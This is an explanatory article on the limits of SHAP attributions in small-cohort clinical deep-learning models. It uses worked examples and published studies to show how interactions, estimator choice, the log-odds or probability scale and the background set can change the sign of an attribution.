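# Can SHAP attributions from small-cohort clinical deep-learning models support claims about the direction of a feature's effect?

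## What a SHAP value is and what "direction" can mean

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a machine-learning model's prediction for a single case into signed contributions, one for each input feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, adapting a rule for dividing winnings in cooperative games that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s. SHAP is now one of the most common ways to explain models that are too complicated to read directly, and clinical researchers apply it to models that predict death, complications or disease progression.

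Their articles often contain a sentence like this one: "Increased blood loss and older age significantly elevated risk." It comes from *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, which reports it as a result of a SHAP analysis of patients with type 2 diabetes. The sentence looks like one finding, but a reader could take it to mean any of four things:

- (a) In this patient, the amount of blood lost pushed the model's prediction above the baseline, which is the model's average prediction.
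- (b) The model's prediction rises as blood loss rises.
- (c) Patients who lose more blood have low blood pressure after surgery more often.
- (d) Losing more blood would cause low blood pressure after surgery.

Claim (a) is about the sign of one SHAP value. Claims (b), (c) and (d) are about the direction of change in, respectively, the prediction, the frequency of the outcome among patients, and the outcome under an intervention. SHAP values give (a) directly if the calculation is sound, but each of the others needs evidence that SHAP values do not contain. For example, the hypotension article includes dependence plots, which set each patient's value of a feature against the SHAP value for that feature. The blood loss plot showed no clear trend, so even (b) was doubtful for blood loss.

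A methods section can make this slide when it defines SHAP values. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* states correctly that a patient's SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's prediction. Two sentences later, it defines a positive value as meaning that "the feature increases risk" and a negative one as protective. Li, Abulimiti and colleagues (2026) are more careful and make only claim (b) in *An explainable machine learning model for type B aortic dissection identification*. They write that a lower lymphocyte percentage and a higher monocyte count went with "a higher predicted probability" of dissection, a tear in the wall of the aorta.

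### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is the number of features. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. $x_S$ is the patient's values on the features in $S$, and $f_S(x_S)$ is the model's output when only those values are known. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights that change by the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. (The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.) If the patient's features are revealed one at a time, the SHAP value is the average change in output when feature $i$ is revealed,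 taken over all possible orders.

*Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with three drugs in place of features and a response rate in place of a prediction. Drugs A, B and C together produce a response in 90% of patients, and drug A alone produces a response in 40%. Adding A raises the response rate by 20 points when patients already take B, by 5 points when they take C, and by 10 points when they take both. Across all the orders in which the drugs can be added, A comes first in a third, directly after B in a sixth, directly after C in a sixth, and last in a third, so its share is 40/3 + 20/6 + 5/6 + 10/3 = 20.83 points. B gets 33.33 and C gets 35.83, and the three shares sum to 90. A's share is about half of what it achieves alone because each share depends on what the other drugs already achieve. A feature's SHAP value depends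 on the other features in the same way.

A trained neural network needs a value for every input, so it can't run with features left out. SHAP therefore replaces $f_S(x_S)$ with the model's expected output given the features in $S$. In practice, software fills in the missing features with values from a background set of patients, and the choice of that set can change the sign of a SHAP value.

Whatever the choice, the values add up:

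$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, illustrate it with an average risk of 10% and a patient at 15%: age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1, which makes the 5 points of difference. (Many analyses do this sum in log-odds, the scale on which most classifiers add up their evidence before converting it to a probability.)

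Lundberg and Lee proved that this formula is the only one that meets three conditions: the contributions add up, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's SHAP value doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are reasonable rules for dividing up a prediction, but they don't concern whether the outcome happened or what the prediction would have been if the feature had taken a different value.

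### The linear case

The simplest model is a weighted sum, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$, where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $b$ a constant. If absent features are filled in without regard to the known ones, the SHAP value reduces to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

with $\bar{x}_i$ the mean of the feature in the background set. Suppose the weight for age is 0.03 per year and the mean age is 60. A patient of 70 gets +0.3 and a patient of 50 gets −0.3. The prediction rises with age at exactly the same rate for both. The two signs differ only because one patient is older than average and the other younger, so a positive sign may mean nothing more than "above average on a feature with a positive weight".

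A positive SHAP value may also mean that a case is below average on a feature with a negative weight. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues simulate a model with weights of 6 and −3 and examine one case where the negatively weighted feature is 0.614, compared with a mean of about 5. That feature's SHAP value is +12.55. A reader who saw only the plus sign would conclude that the feature raises the prediction, but in this model every increase in it lowers the prediction. The sign shows the direction of the effect only when read with the feature's value, which is why SHAP plots usually colour each patient's point by whether that value is high or low.

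Lundberg and Lee's original paper gives the constant $b$ as the baseline of a linear model, which is correct when every feature has a mean of zero, but not in general. The baseline is the average prediction, $b+\sum_j w_j\bar{x}_j$. In the same example, the simulated model has a constant of −10 but a baseline of 6.839. Adding the two SHAP values, 11.07 and 12.55, to this baseline gives the prediction of 30.459.

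In a linear model, a feature's SHAP values $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$ average to exactly zero over the background set, however large the weight. Even an influential feature therefore has SHAP values on both sides of zero. This spread is not evidence that the feature is weak or lacks a direction.

### What an interaction does to the sign

Neural networks are rarely weighted sums. They can represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and then the tidy link between sign and direction breaks. A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show it:

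$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-3x_1x_2$$

The baseline is a patient with neither feature, (0,0), for whom the prediction is 0. For patient (1,0) the prediction is 1. Revealing $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so $x_1$ gets +1 and $x_2$ gets 0. For patient (1,1) the prediction is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If $x_1$ comes first, the output goes from 0 to 1, a change of +1. If it comes second, $x_2$ has already raised the output to 1, and revealing $x_1$ lowers it to −1, a change of −2. $x_1$ gets the average of these two changes, −0.5.

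| Patient ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (1,1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both patients with $x_1=1$ have correct SHAP values for that feature, though one is +1 and the other is −0.5. The prediction rises with $x_1$ among patients without $x_2$ and falls among patients with it, so the effect of $x_1$ has no single direction. Averaging over the cohort hides this difference. If a share $p$ of patients has $x_2$, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by $1-3p$ on average. With the same model and a cohort of 60, the average change is +0.25 when 15 patients have $x_2$ and −0.25 when 25 do.

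A weaker interaction is more misleading. If we replace the 3 with 1.5, patient (1,1) has a prediction of 0.5, and $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of +0.25, the average of +1 and −0.5. Every patient with $x_1=1$ then has a SHAP value of +1 or +0.25 for it, and every other patient has zero, so a dependence plot for $x_1$ would show a clear rise. But for patients with $x_2=1$, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.5. The plot doesn't show this because the same change lowers the SHAP value of $x_2$ from +1 to +0.25, and that drop appears in the plot for $x_2$.

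Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found the same thing in a heart disease model. They imagine a doctor with a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and 53-year-olds have values around zero, so the doctor concludes that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rose with age among a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but the prediction fell with age when they changed only that patient's age. They attribute the mismatch to the other features, whose SHAP values may change with age. Among similar patients with exercise-induced chest pain, for example, the SHAP value for that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5.

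They show that, in general, the plot is guaranteed to track the prediction only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, each of one feature. A linear model is additive, and so is one with a curved effect of age, as long as the curve is the same for everybody. There is no such guarantee for a neural network trained without special constraints, though it may be nearly additive among patients who resemble each other. Padmanabhan and colleagues go further and advise against using SHAP at all to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk. That seems too strong for nearly additive models, but it rightly leaves whoever makes claim (b) to show that the model's predictions behave that way.

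### From the prediction to the patients

Claim (c) is about what happened to patients, and a model's prediction can rise with a feature even when the outcome does not become more common as that feature rises in the data. Liu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Machine learning–driven risk prediction of delayed cerebral ischemia after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, trained a neural network on 393 patients to predict a late loss of blood supply to the brain after a burst aneurysm. From the SHAP analysis, they reported that higher inflammatory markers, which included the ratio of C-reactive protein to lymphocytes, were "consistently associated" with increased risk. In one patient, a ratio of 30.9 contributed +0.0946 to the predicted risk, which is a fair example of claim (a). Among the training patients, however, the median ratio was 5.57 in those who developed the complication and 6.07 in those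 who did not (p = 0.447).

The network could still be right. The ratio's 75th percentile is higher among patients with the complication (27.14 against 16.96), so very high values may be informative, and a feature can also help a model in combination with other features. But the sentence about inflammatory markers reads as a claim about patients, and the patient data do not clearly support it for this marker.

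The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the data show a direction that the SHAP summary leaves out. In *Development and validation of an explainable neural network model for predicting progression*, Xiong, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 245 patients with diabetic kidney disease. In the full cohort of 349, the disease progressed in 94 of 233 patients aged 60 or over (40%) and in 64 of 116 younger ones (55%). The SHAP values for age "fluctuated around zero", from which Xiong and colleagues infer that age makes a limited independent contribution. Yet age ranked third of the four features by average size of SHAP value, slightly ahead of nerve damage, and the linear formula would lead one to expect values on both sides of zero.

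Claim (d) is even harder to support. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the finding on age may partly reflect survival bias, since many older high-risk patients had died or dropped out of follow-up before they could be counted. If so, older patients in the cohort do progress less often, but this doesn't show that ageing protects the kidneys. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known risk model that associated asthma with fewer complications. The pattern was real, but it arose because patients with asthma had received more aggressive care, so reading it as a causal effect of asthma would have been dangerous.

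An accurate model can still use a feature in a way that is misleading about cause. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose and from the carbohydrates in a patient's breakfast. High carbohydrate intake gets negative SHAP values because the breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading, so the model lowers its estimate of diabetes. Carbohydrates have no health benefit in the example. Some clinical papers now warn against inferring cause from SHAP values, including *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment. It says that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality or a woman's age is no evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth.

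### How a neural network is trained, and why a small cohort matters

All this treats the model as fixed, but what a neural network learns from a few hundred patients depends partly on chance.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple curved or bent function, which lets the network represent interactions between inputs. The last layer produces the prediction. Deep learning uses networks with several layers between input and output.

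Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The software compares the predictions for a small batch of patients with their actual outcomes and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the size of the errors. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this batch by batch, going through the whole cohort many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Training usually stops after a fixed number of epochs, or when the loss on patients held out of training no longer improves.

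Chance affects a network's starting weights, the order of the patients during training, and often the split into training and test patients. The computer makes these random choices with a generator that starts from a chosen number, the random seed. The same seed, data and software should reproduce the same network, up to small numerical differences. A new seed gives a network with different weights, which may predict about equally well while using the features differently. Statisticians call the existence of many such models multiplicity.

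A large cohort rules out most of the wrong ways a model could depend on a feature, because they would produce visible errors in many patients, but a small cohort rules out few of them. A network with 16 input features and one hidden layer of 32 units has 577 adjustable parameters, far more than data from 300 patients can determine. Details of how it uses each feature may then depend on the random seed or on a handful of unusual patients.

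In *Development of a machine learning-based mortality prediction model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 308 patients, few of whom had died, to predict death from COVID-19 among people with mental disorders. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With 16 features selected by LASSO, a regression method that discards weak predictors, six of their eight models reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training patients, so the small training set could not show which of the six was best. On the 131 test patients, the eight models' AUCs ranged from 0.468, slightly worse than chance, to 0.911 for the neural network.

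The network's lead also depended on the choice of inputs. When Zhang and colleagues selected the features by two other methods, the neural network again scored 1.0 in training, but no model exceeded 0.795 on the test patients with one selection or 0.768 with the other. The test set is also too small to give a precise score, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.911 runs from 0.832 to 0.990. In the kidney study, the network of Xiong and colleagues scored higher on its 104 test patients (0.742) than on its training patients (0.646), most likely because of a lucky split.

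Zhang and colleagues then computed SHAP values for the network with the best test score. Hormone therapy, alkaline phosphatase and lymphocyte count ranked highest. These values describe only that network, and another seed might have produced a different network.

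## Computing SHAP values for a neural network, and the choices that can change a sign

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every possible group of known features. A network with 16 inputs has 65,536 such groups, and each group requires an average over the background set. With 300 background patients, that comes to nearly 20 million runs of the network for every patient explained. Most software therefore approximates the values, and two approximations can give the same feature opposite signs for the same patient. The formula also leaves several choices to the analyst, and these can change a sign even when the calculation is exact.

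### How the estimators work

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which suits any model because it only needs to run it. It picks a group of features and builds hybrid patients, each with the explained patient's values for the features in the group and one background patient's values for the rest. The average prediction for these hybrids is the output for that group. After many groups, Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression with one row per group and one column per feature, holding 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients are the SHAP values. A group of $s$ features out of $M$ has the weight

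$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of groups of that size. With four features, groups of one or three weigh 0.25 and groups of two weigh 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression return exact Shapley values if it includes every group. In practice the software draws a random sample of groups, so a second run gives slightly different values, and one close to zero can change sign. By default the software may also drop weak features and give them a SHAP value of exactly zero, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

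Permutation SHAP starts from a background patient and switches the features one at a time, in a random order, to the explained patient's values. It credits each feature with the change in the prediction when that feature is switched, and averages these changes over many orders and background patients. Running each order forwards and then backwards removes much of the randomness that comes from the choice of orders, and gives the exact answer if features interact only in pairs. In the earlier example with two interacting features, one pass in each direction gives the exact −0.5 for $x_1$.

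Deep SHAP is much faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It adapts an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the patient's data and on a reference input. For each unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier. Combining these multipliers backwards through the layers gives a multiplier for each feature, and the feature's SHAP value is its multiplier times the difference between the patient's value and the reference value. In Lundberg and Lee's original version, the reference is the average patient. The current SHAP software instead uses each of many background patients as a reference and averages the results. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) gave a theoretical justification for this approach.

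With a fixed background set, Deep SHAP has no random step, but it is still an approximation. It treats each unit as a straight line between the reference and the patient, which can put a SHAP value on the wrong side of zero. Take a network with two hidden units and two yes-or-no features:

$$f=\max(0,\;x_1+2x_2-2)-0.8\,\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

The output is 0.2 for a patient with both features and 0 for everyone else. If the background is a patient with neither feature, the exact SHAP values for a patient with both are +0.1 each. Between these two patients, the first unit's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so Deep SHAP gives it a multiplier of 1/3. The second unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is then 1/3 − 0.8 × 1/2 = −0.067, and that of $x_2$ is +0.267. So $x_1$ gets a negative value although it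 never lowers the prediction. The two values still sum to 0.2, so the software's built-in check that the values add up would not detect the error.

Gradient-based versions use expected gradients. The software picks a random background patient and a random point on the straight line between that patient and the explained one. It calculates how fast the output changes with each feature at that point, multiplies the rate by the difference between the two patients' values, and averages over many draws. Arize's *What Is Deep SHAP (Deep Explainer)?*, a page from a company that sells model-monitoring tools, recommends running this method and Deep SHAP together as "a cheap sanity check". For a network with one hidden layer, explained in log-odds, this check cannot detect Deep SHAP's approximation errors. Each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average gradient equals its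 Deep SHAP multiplier, and the two methods agree apart from sampling noise. In the example above, expected gradients also give $x_1$ −0.067. Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP are better checks because they approach the exact values as they run longer.

Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, compared Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP on networks that predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and were almost always right, but the two methods' explanations of the predictions agreed little. Each molecule had 2,048 features, so Kernel SHAP could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of features, which may explain much of the disagreement. A clinical network with 12 inputs has only 4,096 groups, so an analyst can run all of them and check whether Deep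 SHAP got the signs right.

### Log-odds or probability

Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and predicts log-odds equal to $x$. The background set has four patients, with values 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the patient to explain has $x=1$. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the patient's output minus the baseline, which is the mean output over the background set. In log-odds, the baseline is 2.5, so the SHAP value is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. In probability, the background predictions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and almost exactly 1, which average 0.625. The patient's prediction is 0.731, so the SHAP value is 0.731 − 0.625 = +0.106.

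The prediction always rises with $x$ on both scales. The signs differ because the patient at 10 pulls the average log-odds far up but can't have a probability above 1. Every patient with $x$ between 0.51 and 2.5 has a negative SHAP value in log-odds and a positive one in probability. The log-odds option in Kernel SHAP's software averages the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. Here that gives a baseline of 0.511 and a SHAP value of +0.489, so two papers could both report "log-odds" and still disagree about the sign.

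Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, estimated how often SHAP values computed on the log-odds and probability scales differ in sign. They simulated a million cases at each of several settings of a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the sign differed in 6.45% of cases if the average log-odds was 0 and in 10.71% if it was 1. With contributions a hundred times smaller, the signs almost always agreed, because the curve from log-odds to probability is almost straight over a short range. With contributions a hundred times larger, the signs differed in about 21% of cases, but few clinical models have contributions that large.

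They explain that learning a feature's value both shifts the expected log-odds and reduces uncertainty about them. In probability, the reduced uncertainty alone can move the average prediction. When the average log-odds are positive, a feature at exactly its mean therefore gets a positive SHAP value in probability but zero in log-odds. By symmetry, when the outcome is rare and the average log-odds are negative, such a feature gets a slightly negative value in probability.

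Some software functions return a yes-or-no classification rather than a probability, so an analyst can also compute SHAP values for the classification by accident. At the middle setting, Kumar and Chandran found that about 17% of SHAP values had a different sign when computed for the classification instead of the probability.

Log-odds is the safer scale for a claim about direction, because a dependence plot is guaranteed to track the prediction only if the model is additive, and a model that is additive in log-odds is usually not additive in probability. A statement about how far one patient's risk is from the average should use the probability scale. Authors should report which scale they used, because the choice also affects feature rankings. In SHAP's official worked example *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, two features have SHAP values of −0.506 and −6 in log-odds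 but −0.113 and −0.027 in probability.

### The background set

The same patient, $x=1$, can get quite different SHAP values from the same model if only the background set changes:

| Background values | SHAP value, log-odds | SHAP value, probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | −1.5 | +0.106 |
| 0, 0, 0 | +1.0 | +0.231 |
| 0, 10 | −4.0 | −0.019 |
| 2.5 (the mean of all four) | −1.5 | −0.193 |

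If the patient at 10 were the only one who died, the third row would be a class-balanced background, with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. The fourth row replaces the patients with their average, as in the original Deep SHAP, and this reverses the sign in probability. For large background sets, the SHAP software suggests a milder version, summarising the patients by the centres of a few clusters. These centres may also describe impossible patients, such as one whose sex is 0.4.

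Each of these values is calculated correctly but compares the patient with a different background group. In an additive model, changing the background shifts all of a feature's marginal SHAP values by the same amount, so signs can change while the slope in the dependence plot stays the same. If the model has interactions, the slope can change too.

Two early studies used clinical data to test how the background set affects SHAP values. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, used 44,918 intensive-care admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, then ran Deep SHAP on 13,476 held-out admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random background sets from the training data and measured how much the SHAP values varied.

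The variance for age, summed over all the explained admissions, fell from 153.31 with 100 background patients to 11.21 with 1,000. On the probability scale, the typical standard deviation per patient was about 0.11 with the small background and 0.03 with the large one. Across the 21 variables, the larger background cut the variance by a factor of 5 to 23. Rankings also became steadier. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and measured the overlap between the variables in each quarter, which rose from 0.868 to 0.924, where 1 is perfect. A stricter score for the exact order rose from 0.432 to only 0.644.

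These figures understate the problem for signs because Yuan and colleagues calculated the variance of the absolute SHAP values. A value that jumped between +0.05 and −0.05 would count as perfectly stable. They didn't report how often signs changed.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, used the same intensive-care database to compare a background set with the original death rate of 8.8% to one in which half the patients had died. With the original mix, they marked 14 points on the SHAP plot that broke the general pattern, such as one for an older patient whose age seemed to lower the risk. Eleven of the 14 disappeared with the balanced background.

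A tidier plot is not necessarily more accurate, because interactions produce real exceptions to the pattern. The balanced background also changes the feature value at which the SHAP value is zero. Suppose the model gives age a weight of 0.03 per year, survivors average 60 years old and those who died average 72. If 10% of the background patients died, their mean age is 61.2, and a 64-year-old patient has a SHAP value for age of +0.084. If 50% died, the mean is 66, and the same patient's value is −0.06.

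Liu and colleagues then also balanced the set of patients they explained, cutting it from 8,982 to 1,579, and report that this corrected two of the three remaining odd points. Most likely, those two patients were no longer in the set, since a patient's Deep SHAP value doesn't depend on which other patients are explained. The last odd point was a patient with very high chloride and an unusually high SHAP value for it. When they lowered the chloride to the level of the most similar patient, the SHAP value turned negative. They consider this patient a true outlier, but the network may also have seen too few patients with such high chloride to learn anything reliable about them.

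Training new networks on only the top few variables also tested the rankings. With the top three, balancing raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.747, but the gain had disappeared by the top 12. The confidence interval for the full network's AUC ran from 0.814 to 0.841, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

Later work has not settled the question. In *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance*, Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network and two other types of model on 7,601 records of patients with type 2 diabetes, using from 10% to 100% of the training data. They conclude that larger background sets give more stable SHAP values, and that the top feature keeps its rank while the others change. However, they used each training set as its own background, so the model and the background changed together. Their example variances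 are 0.0028 with all the data and 0.0001 with 10% of it, which contradicts their conclusion about stability unless they printed the list in the wrong order.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, created three groups of artificial patients and explained one patient at the centre of group A. In the first dataset the outcome was $x_1+0.2x_2$ for everyone, and both features had positive SHAP values. In the second they changed the formula for group C only, and the SHAP value of $x_2$ for the same patient turned negative. Results were similar for trained networks and the true formulas. This shows that the sign for one patient can depend on the model's predictions for very different patients. It doesn't isolate the effect of the background set, because the function itself changed for group C.

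The way a feature is represented in the background set can also change its SHAP values. In November 2026, Patel took a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on census data and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its age band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands and leaving the model unchanged. For Kernel SHAP, this is equivalent to explaining the model at rounded ages against a background of rounded ages. The SHAP values for age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as they did between runs with different random seeds. The rankings barely changed, with a median rank correlation that was never below 0.979, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people explained. Patel didn't count sign changes, and the model was neither clinical nor a neural network. But clinical studies often band age and laboratory values, and the test suggests that a stable ranking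 is not evidence of stable signed values.

### Marginal or conditional filling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, in which absent features take values that are likely given the known ones. They then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which turns it into marginal filling. Most software still does this. For a group $S$ of known features, the two options are

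$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ is the absent features. The marginal version draws them from the background set whatever the known values are.

Marginal filling creates patients who could not exist, such as one with a systolic blood pressure of 90 from the explained patient and a diastolic pressure of 110 from someone else. The training data contain no such patient, so the network's output for one depends largely on chance variation in training. A small cohort provides little data to constrain that output.

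Conditional filling avoids this problem but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove this for a model $g(B)$ that uses feature $B$ and ignores feature $R$. The conditional SHAP value of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\Big)$$

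Conditional filling can change a sign. Suppose a network's log-odds rise by 1 for each standard deviation of creatinine and don't depend on urea, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 in the cohort. A patient's creatinine is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean and their urea is 2 above. Given urea alone, the expected creatinine is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so urea adds 1.2 to the log-odds if it is filled in first and 0 if it is filled in after creatinine. Its SHAP value is the average, +0.6. The two SHAP values must sum to 0.5, so creatinine gets −0.1, even though the patient's creatinine is above average and the prediction rises with creatinine. Marginal filling gives creatinine +0.5 and urea 0.

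The sign for the unused feature comes entirely from the correlation. Mohseni and colleagues point out that reversing the correlation reverses the sign, even though the model is the same. They also prove that when $m$ features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally among all $m$. A table with systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure comes close to this case.

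For a claim about the model's prediction, marginal filling is the better choice because it gives zero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. It can still give nonzero attributions to suppressor variables, which the model does use. Conditional filling is also hard to do well with few patients, because the analyst must estimate how each group of features depends on the others.

### Training patients or held-out patients

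For a fixed network and background set, a patient's exact SHAP values are the same whether or not the patient was used in training. But a network that has memorised its training data may have fitted its predictions around a training patient to that one person's outcome, and the patient's SHAP values will partly reflect this overfitting. The COVID-19 network described earlier separated the training patients perfectly, so SHAP values from those patients could look much cleaner than values from new ones.

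Held-out patients are therefore the better ones to explain, though in a small cohort there may be only a hundred or so. If the background set also comes from the held-out patients, the baseline changes, and attributions near zero may change sign for that reason alone. An analyst can compare training and held-out patients fairly by using the training patients as the background for both.

### The background set in a small cohort

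A small cohort solves one of these problems, because the analyst can avoid a random draw by using every training patient as the background. The developers of SHAP recommend 100 or 1,000 random background patients because using a whole training set would be "unreasonably expensive". That makes sense for the 31,442 admissions in Yuan and colleagues' training set, but using 300 patients takes only three times as much computation as using 100. The analyst does have to check that the software uses them all, since *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) warns that the library can silently cut a larger background down to 100 random rows.

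The cohort is still a sample of the patients it is meant to represent. If age has a standard deviation of 12 years, the mean age of 300 patients will typically be off by about 0.7 years, and that of 50 patients by 1.7. For patients whose age is that close to the mean, the sign of the age attribution is unreliable. The problem is worse for skewed laboratory values, because a few extreme patients can move the baseline, as the patient at 10 did.

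Rare outcomes are harder to handle. If 5% of 300 patients died, there are 15 deaths. A random background of 50 patients would contain two or three of them on average, and about 6% of such draws would contain none. A balanced background could hold at most 30 different patients, so each patient who died would have ten times as much weight in the baseline as in the full training set. Ihalapathirana and colleagues balanced their data by generating artificial patients between real ones of the same class, but this adds no new information about patients with the outcome. With so few deaths, a balanced background mostly replaces one source of instability with another. It is more useful as a second calculation to find patients whose attribution signs depend on the choice of background.

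## Turning signed values for each patient into one direction

A study that explains 100 patients with a 16-feature network has 1,600 signed values. To write "X increases risk", its authors must reduce the 100 values for X to one direction. They usually look at a plot or calculate one of three numbers: the average SHAP value, the average size of the SHAP values, or the correlation between the feature and its SHAP values. All three can mislead even when every SHAP value is correct. Take the earlier model $f=x_1+x_2-3x_1x_2$ with one patient of each kind, and use the same four patients as the background set, so that the baseline is 0.25:

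| Patient ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.125 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +0.125 |
| (0,1) | 1 | +0.625 |
| (1,1) | −1 | −0.625 |

The effect of $x_1$ has no single direction in this model. The SHAP values of $x_1$ average exactly zero, their mean absolute value is 0.375, and their rank correlation with $x_1$ is −0.45. One could therefore report that $x_1$ has no effect, that it matters a good deal, or that higher values of it lower the prediction.

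### Reading the plots

A beeswarm plot has one row per feature, ordered by the average size of the SHAP values, and each row has one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for the feature is low or high, often from blue to red. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, making the row thicker where there are more patients.

In a SHAP summary plot, the order of the colours gives the direction. If the red dots (high feature values) lie to the right of the blue ones (low values), the SHAP values rise with the feature. The side of zero where most dots lie does not show the direction. In a linear model with a positive weight, every patient below the mean gets a negative SHAP value. For a skewed laboratory value such as C-reactive protein, most patients are below the mean, so most dots would lie on the left even though the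 prediction rises with C-reactive protein.

Kang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, made this mistake with a tree-based model that predicts lasting nerve pain in 480 patients with shingles. They read age as raising the risk because its dots all lay to the right of zero, and albumin, a blood protein, as lowering it because its dots clustered on the left. The positions of the dots don't support these directions, although the rank correlations of 0.86 for age and −0.83 for albumin do.

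*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes each row of a beeswarm plot as a dependence plot with the feature-value axis replaced by colour, which cannot preserve the shape of a curve that rises and falls. It also objects to using one red-blue scale both for feature values and for positive and negative SHAP values, because readers may confuse the two. For those who won't inspect the curves, it suggests dropping the colour or reporting only how widely the SHAP values spread. Either change would remove the direction from the plot. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the majority's dots can hide a small but clinically important subgroup, which may be only five dots in a cohort of 100.

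A dependence plot shows each patient's SHAP value against the feature's value, so a reader can see bends and thresholds. The direction comes from the slope of the dots, not their height, because the height depends on the background set. In an additive model, patients of the same age have the same SHAP value for age, so the dots form a thin line. If their SHAP values differ substantially, the model has interactions involving age or the SHAP estimates are noisy. Many papers draw a smooth curve through the dots, but in a small cohort a handful of patients can determine the curve's direction at its ends.

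### The average signed value

If the explained patients are also the background set, each feature's exact marginal SHAP values average zero. This is true of every model, linear or not, with or without interactions, and it explains the zero average in the table.

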